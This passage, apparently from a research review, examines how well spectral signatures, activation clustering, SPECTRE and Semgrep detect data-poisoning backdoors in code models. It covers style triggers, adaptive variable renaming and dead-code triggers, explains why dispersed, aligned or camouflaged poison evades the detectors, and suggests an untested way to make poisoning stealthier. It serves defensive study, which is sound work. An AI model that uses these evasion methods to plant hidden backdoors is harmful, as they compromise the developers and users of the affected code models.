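For activation clustering, she reduced the dimensions with PCA or t-SNE, then grouped the examples with k-means or agglomerative clustering, which starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two. The best F1 was 0.40, on AST-T5 with 20% of examples poisoned, where flagging every example would score 0.33. On clean data, the share of examples falsely flagged ranged from 1% (PCA with agglomerative clustering) to 61% (t-SNE with k-means), both on CodeT5+. A rule that flags the smaller of two clusters can flag at most half the examples, so the study must have used some other rule to choose the poisoned cluster.

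Improta concludes that poisoned examples without a trigger leave no distinct pattern. For spectral signatures, a simpler explanation is that the detector used the encoder output, and the encoder in these models receives only the description, which the attacker did not change. Two examples with the same description would have identical encoder outputs, even if one had secure code and the other insecure code. The detector may have done better than chance on CodeT5+ only because the attacker poisoned particular kinds of task, whose descriptions resemble one another. Context vectors or decoder states also depend on the code and might reveal more.

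The dataset is also very small, with about 1,200 training examples, of which 60 are poisoned at a 5% rate. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to d/ε, which is about 15,000 for CodeBERT's 768 dimensions (d) and 5% poisoning (ε). A larger dataset might give a different result, but more examples would not help a detector whose input contains no trace of the poison.

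Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better than both detectors, with an F1 of 0.40 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 20%. It examines the part of the example that the attacker changed and needs no trained model. It still missed about 40% of the poisoned examples and flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples when none were poisoned.

### Triggers made from ordinary code

The attack by Ye and colleagues, which rewrites common constructs as rare equivalents, does use a trigger, but one that a programmer might have written. In this invented example, the second loop does the same as the first:

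```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (v[i] < 0) count++;
}
```

```cpp
int i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= n) break;
    if (v[i] < 0) count++;
    i++;
}
```

They list 25 such patterns, including naming loop variables `o` and `p` and writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`. They measure how common each pattern is in The Stack, a large collection of public code, and keep those found in fewer than 10% of the examples. They also prefer patterns that a model learns within the first few rounds of training. Rarity matters because clean examples that contain the pattern teach the model to ignore it. When 60% of the clean data contained the trigger pattern, fewer than half of the attacks worked on average.

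The attack usually worked more than 90% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned, across defect detection, clone detection, translation, repair and summarization in six programming languages. The defense tests compared the attack with three triggers that add something to the code: adaptive renaming, a fixed addition to identifiers, and fixed dead code. Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, in percent, at a 10% poisoning rate.

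| Model | Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Adaptive renaming | 44.7 / 0 | 81.7 / 2.0 |
| CodeT5 | Fixed addition to names | 99.2 / 0.2 | 65.6 / 1.8 |
| CodeT5 | Dead code | 40.0 / 26.3 | 43.6 / 4.4 |
| CodeT5 | Style | 16.1 / 23.2 | 19.5 / 4.1 |
| StarCoder | Adaptive renaming | 99.3 / 0 | 43.6 / 5.7 |
| StarCoder | Fixed addition to names | 76.8 / 22.2 | 36.4 / 4.5 |
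| StarCoder | Dead code | 100 / 0 | 23.2 / 3.6 |
| StarCoder | Style | 48.4 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 3.3 |

On CodeT5, both detectors caught fewer style triggers than any other kind, and activation clustering did worse than chance on them. Ye and colleagues' style-trigger attack has the lowest detection rate when averaged over four defenses, two of them newer than these detectors. They conclude that its rate is consistently the lowest, but on StarCoder, spectral signatures caught a larger share of the style triggers than of the dead-code triggers.

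Style triggers also leave a trace that was mostly missing from the code search results. Spectral signatures flagged poisoned examples almost five times as often as clean ones on CodeT5, and about nine times as often on StarCoder. Recall may be low partly because the detector flagged so little data. If 10% of the inspected examples were poisoned, it flagged under 6% of all inspected examples for style triggers, compared with 10% for adaptive renaming on CodeT5. Discarding the usual 15% would catch more poisoned examples, but the published rates do not show how many more.

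Under the variance argument, the trace may be weaker because the trigger shifts a representation along directions in which clean code already varies. Many clean programs contain some of the rare patterns, and a rewritten loop changes a program about as much as ordinary differences between programmers do. Ye and colleagues did not examine the representations directly, so this explanation is a guess.

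The 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder is a decoder-only model twice the size of the Qwen2.5-Coder model that Le and colleagues tried. It is still small compared with the coding models that developers used in 2026, and there seem to be no tests of either detector on larger open code models.

Rewriting the code could remove style triggers without first detecting them. Ye and colleagues asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned examples in a standard style. The rewrites removed 78% to 100% of the inserted triggers, depending on the model and the trigger, but only 48% to 77% of the style triggers. They also tried a fixed rule that converts every loop to one format. With the `for (;;)` trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 7% when the rule used a different `for` loop format, but rose to 99% when it used the trigger's own format.

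## Why triggers that vary from sample to sample are harder to detect

A trigger whose text varies greatly from one example to the next can still be easy to detect, because spectral signatures use only the model's representations, and the trigger's effect on those can vary very little. In the summarization data of Yang and colleagues, spectral signatures caught nearly all the fixed dead code and about as much of the grammatical dead code, which varies. They caught very few of the renamed variables, which also vary.

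### A geometric explanation

Yang and colleagues explain AFRAIDOOR's stealth with a drawing of data points on a plane, where a decision boundary separates two labels. Fixed and grammatical triggers are chosen without regard to the target label, so the poisoned examples cluster on the wrong side of the boundary, and the model has to bend the boundary a long way to fit them. Adversarial variable names should differ in three ways. The edits are small, so each poisoned example stays near clean ones. The attacker chooses the names for the target label, so they move the example towards the boundary or across it. The names also vary between programs, so the poisoned examples do not cluster.

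The drawing illustrates an idea and does not plot measured representations. It also fits poorly with the researchers' description of their method. They write that they chose an attack aimed at one fixed output because this makes the adversarial features of different inputs "closer". The algorithm makes that plausible. It blanks out every local variable, then finds the word in a 15,000-word vocabulary that should do most to bring the small model's output closer to the target. If that word is not a valid name or the program already uses it, the algorithm takes the next best. Since the target never changes, it may often choose the same words.

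The account combines three explanations that make different predictions:

- **Dispersion:** the poisoned examples no longer share one direction, so no single direction gains much variance.
- **Alignment:** the trigger pushes code towards features that the target's own clean examples have, so the shift away from clean code is small.
- **Camouflage:** the trigger resembles ordinary variation between programs, so the shift runs along directions in which clean code already varies widely. Ye and colleagues make this argument for code in general. Many different programs do the same job, so a detector has trouble telling a legitimate variant from a trigger.

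### The three explanations in numbers

In the invented example from earlier, clean programs have a variance of 1 along the trigger direction and 2 along function length, and the trigger shifts 5% of the programs by 5 units. The top singular vector then points along the trigger direction.

Suppose the attacker disperses the signal by splitting the same 5% evenly over ten triggers, each of which shifts programs by 5 units in a direction perpendicular to the others. Only 0.5% of the programs shift in each direction, so the variance there is 1 + 25 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1.12. This is well below the variance of 2 along function length, so the top vector points along function length and misses all ten groups. A score that uses the top three vectors includes at most two trigger directions, and covering function length and all ten triggers takes eleven vectors.

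A shift of 2 units instead of 5 can represent alignment, and a variance of 25 instead of 1 among clean programs along the trigger direction can represent camouflage. The table gives the approximate recall when the defender discards 7.5% of the programs, assuming all variation is normally distributed.

| Case | Top vector points along | Recall, top vector | Recall, scoring along the trigger directions |
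|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | trigger | 99% | 99% |
| Dispersion, ten directions | function length | 7.5% | 89%, with k = 11 |
| Alignment, shift of 2 | function length | 7.5% | 48% |
| Camouflage, clean variance of 25 | trigger | 20% | 20% |

A defender can largely undo dispersion by using more singular vectors. Under alignment, using the right direction helps, but half the poison still goes undetected because it overlaps with clean code. Under camouflage, the top singular vector already points in the right direction, but the defense still misses most of the poison because a shift of 5 units is only one standard deviation of ordinary variation.

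The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved also shows why dispersed triggers are harder to detect. It applies only when the average clean example and the average poisoned example are far enough apart. Splitting the poison over ten directions reduces the distance between them from 5 to about 1.6, because the ten shifts partly cancel in the average. It also spreads out the poisoned group, which raises the required distance from 15.5 to 20.5.

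### Testing dispersion

The clearest demonstration of dispersion comes from images. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that divides the poisoned images into groups and alters a different pixel in each group. At test time the attacker alters all of these pixels at once, which makes the trigger stronger than any in the training data. Spectral signatures almost removed the backdoor when 500 poisoned images shared one altered pixel. When the same number of images was split between two pixels, 91.4% of attacks still worked after the defense, because the poison then lay along two directions and the defense scores samples along only one. With three pixels, 97.0% still worked.

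Grammatical triggers on code are much less dispersed than their text suggests. On summarization at a 5% poisoning rate, a single vector was enough to catch 95% of them. Every template in the grammar has to produce the same summary, so the model can learn one feature for all of them, such as an impossible numerical test followed by an exception or a print statement. On method names the detector needed a second vector, but detecting a trigger scattered over many directions would take many more.

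The model may not merge the templates when it has few examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 89% of the fixed triggers on summarization and none of the grammatical ones. Either dispersion or a weaker shift in a common direction could explain this. The evidence is thin, though, because the published percentages match counts out of 64 poisoned functions, far fewer than the 1,500 in the training set. Recall for fixed triggers also dropped to 67% at 1% poisoning and rose to 91% at 5%, so individual figures seem noisy.

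Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suggested that dead code shows up in many dimensions, which was an early form of the dispersion argument. Their results for grammatical triggers at 1% fit the argument on Java but not on Python.

If adaptive triggers are harder to detect because their signal is dispersed across several directions, recall should start near chance and rise as the score includes more of those directions. On summarization, however, when the detector discarded 7.5% of the data, recall fell from 15.4% with one vector to 2.42% with three, below the 7.5% expected by chance.

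Recall below chance means that the poisoned functions lie unusually close to the average along the directions used in the score, as they would if they were more alike than clean functions are. A scattered group with ordinary variation would not give recall below chance. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* constructs an extreme case in which all the poison sits at a single point and the clean data has a large variance in other directions. After projection onto the top direction, the poison lands near the centre of the clean data, and filtering can only raise the poisoned share of what remains.

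The clustering results also suggest that the renamed functions moved together, since one of the two clusters contained 91% of them. Neither result rules out dispersion in directions below the top three, where the detector in the 2026 re-evaluation may have found the trigger.

### Testing alignment

The detector caught far more renamed functions in method name prediction than in summarization, which is the opposite of what alignment would lead us to expect. Alignment works only if there are clean examples with the target's features for the poisoned ones to resemble. It should therefore make renamed functions harder to detect in method name prediction, where the target is an ordinary name and the attacker's small model learned the same task.

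That is evidence against alignment as the main explanation, unless better-fitted names also move many functions in the same direction, as suggested earlier. Alignment would then make the shift both shorter and more uniform, which have opposite effects on detection.

Images provide a more direct test. In a label-consistent attack, the attacker takes pictures that belong to the target label, makes them hard to recognise, and adds a small patch to each corner, so that the network learns to rely on the patches. Hayase and colleagues tested spectral signatures against several versions of this attack. When the attacker had used an image generator to blend the pictures with other classes, the method removed 47 of 250 poisoned images, 28 of 125 and none of 62. When the attacker had instead made small adversarial changes to the pixels, it removed all 250, 1 of 125 and none of 62.

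SPECTRE, the detector proposed in the same paper, removed every poisoned image in all of these tests. The poisoned images therefore still differed from clean ones in some direction, though giving them the right content had weakened the signal. The top singular vector missed that direction because clean images varied more along others.

### Function length and the missed examples

Variation in clean code may camouflage these triggers, but this is hard to test directly because nobody has published how much clean code varies along the direction in which renaming shifts a function's representation. Human readers seem to have similar trouble. One of the three engineers who searched the AFRAIDOOR data by eye found no common pattern and marked messy code as poisoned.

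Le and colleagues looked for a pattern in the detector's mistakes. For each representation model, they took the best setting against the adaptive trigger and compared the poisoned functions it caught with those it missed and with the clean functions it removed by mistake. The table gives the average length in tokens and the average number of trigger insertions for each group, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

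| Representation | ε | Length: caught / missed / clean but removed | Insertions: caught / missed | Insertions per token: caught / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1% | 92 / 114 / 80 | 47 / 57 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| CodeBERT | 5% | 126 / 164 / 107 | 49 / 57 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| CodeBERT | 10% | 91 / 118 / 100 | 41 / 45 | 0.45 / 0.38 |
| CodeT5 | 1% | 102 / 74 / 89 | 42 / 23 | 0.41 / 0.31 |
| CodeT5 | 5% | 59 / 44 / 73 | 60 / 31 | 1.01 / 0.71 |
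| CodeT5 | 10% | 120 / 41 / 72 | 43 / 27 | 0.36 / 0.66 |

The detector missed the longer functions when it used CodeBERT's representations and the shorter ones when it used CodeT5's. Complexity, measured as the number of conditions and loops, follows the same pattern. At 5%, the functions missed with CodeBERT averaged 4.6 conditions and loops, compared with 3.4 for the caught ones. With CodeT5, the missed functions averaged 1.5 and the caught ones 5.0.

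Le and colleagues conclude that length and complexity can magnify the representation of clean code so much that the detector flags it as poison. The clean functions removed by mistake support this, because in all six rows they and the caught poisoned functions are either both shorter or both longer, on average, than the missed poisoned functions. The CodeBERT detector appears to flag shorter functions more readily, and the CodeT5 detector longer ones, whether or not they contain a trigger. Length and complexity therefore compete with the trigger for the top directions, and the detector catches the poisoned functions that are unusual in both their trigger and their length or complexity.

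The last column suggests that the trigger also matters. In five of the six rows, the caught functions have more insertions per token than the missed ones, though the difference is tiny in the first row. A long function may dilute the effect of renaming, while a short one may have too few variables for renaming to have much effect. That would explain the opposite results for length. The calculation is rough because it divides one group average by another. The two counts must also use different units, since one row has more insertions than tokens. The study doesn't give sample sizes.

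The CodeT5 results may help explain why the adaptive backdoor disappeared at 5% even though some poison remained in the data. The poisoned functions missed with CodeT5 had about half as many insertions as the caught ones, so the model probably learned the trigger less well from them. AFRAIDOOR also failed more often on short test functions, presumably for the same reason.

### The debate over latent separability

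Both detectors assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined problem without some assumption about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector makes can try to violate it.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the BadCS attack on code search, did this for image classifiers in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. In their main experiment, they mislabelled 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and added a trigger to them. The table shows the percentage of these 150 images that each detector removed.

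| Attack | Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | same patch on every image | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | same picture blended into every image | 53.8 | 0 | 96.4 |
| Dynamic | different for each image | 87.8 | 30.6 | 99.8 |
| ISSBA | different for each image | 63.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Adaptive-Blend | random half of the blended picture | 13.3 | 0 | 6.9 |
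| Adaptive-Patch | one of four faint patches | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these attacks compute a new trigger for each image, and SPECTRE still removed almost all their poison. Spectral signatures detected both more easily than Blend, whose trigger never changes. Varying the trigger between samples is therefore not enough to hide poison in an image classifier, just as generating triggers at random from a grammar is not enough in a summarizer.

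In the two attacks in the last rows, which Qi and colleagues designed, the attacker also puts the trigger into extra images and leaves their labels correct. The model can no longer learn that the trigger alone means the target, so it has to combine the trigger with the content of the image, and the poisoned images end up mixed with clean ones. Because the correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, the attacker trains on partial or faint triggers and uses a stronger version at test time.

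An ablation removed one ingredient of Adaptive-Blend at a time. With varied, weakened triggers but no correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and attack success after retraining was 9.1%. With the correctly labelled images but the same full trigger throughout, it removed 28.0%, and attack success was 32.5%. With both, it removed 6.9%, and attack success was 69.0%. The correctly labelled images did more to hide the poison than the varied triggers did, but neither was sufficient alone.

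AFRAIDOOR varies its triggers but gives every poisoned function the attacker's output. An attacker could make it harder to detect by also renaming variables in additional functions and leaving their summaries correct. No one seems to have tested this on code models. The style attack of Ye and colleagues gets a similar effect without extra work when ordinary programs already contain the chosen pattern. A more common pattern might therefore be harder to detect, but it would make a weaker backdoor.

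Qi and colleagues used labels marking which samples were poisoned to fit the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations. Even under the strongest of these attacks, the two groups still differed, though much less than under the other attacks. The same measurement on AFRAIDOOR data would show how far renaming moves a function's representation compared with how much clean functions vary in that direction. It needs no new detector, because experimenters know which functions they poisoned.

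### Whether whitening would help on code

SPECTRE whitens the representations before scoring them, so that natural variation no longer outweighs the variation caused by the trigger. Hayase and colleagues tested how much its robust covariance estimate matters, using the three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images. The method removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 119 with whitening based on an ordinary covariance estimate, and 245 with the robust estimate.

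SPECTRE's outlier score is a compromise between the total length of the whitened representation, which counts every direction equally, and a score that uses only the top direction. With one trigger pixel and 500 poisoned images, filtering by length left 3 poisoned images in the data, filtering by the top direction left 118, and filtering by SPECTRE's score left none. With three trigger pixels and about 62 poisoned images, filtering by length left 22, while the top direction and SPECTRE's score each left 5.

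The method keeps only the top k directions before whitening, and no fixed k worked in all of Hayase and colleagues' experiments. With k = 20, it removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With k = 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case. They therefore run the detector at each k, estimate the covariance from the examples it keeps, and choose the k that gives the whole dataset the highest average score. This rule removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A defender can apply it without knowing which examples are poisoned or retraining a model for each k, but still has to guess the poisoning rate. The rule could also be a better way to choose k for code than Le and colleagues' rough estimate from BLEU.

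There seem to be no published tests of SPECTRE on code models. The 2026 re-evaluation mentions only activation clustering and ONION as other defenses. Pooling 300,000 functions gives SPECTRE's covariance estimate 60 times as many examples as a CIFAR-10 label would. But the pooled functions are probably far more varied than images with one label, which is a disadvantage because the theory behind the estimator assumes that clean data follows a bell curve.

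In the invented example, whitening would reduce the variance of function length to 1, so the ten dispersed directions, each with a variance of 1.12, would become the top ten. The single aligned direction, with a variance of 1.19, would rank first, and recall would rise to about 48%. Under camouflage, whitening would shrink the trigger's shift from 5 units to 1 along with the clean variation, and recall would stay near 20%. If SPECTRE found most of the renamed functions in the summarization data, spectral signatures probably missed them because of natural variation in other directions. If it found few, the renamed functions probably overlap with clean code in every direction, and no choice of k would separate them.
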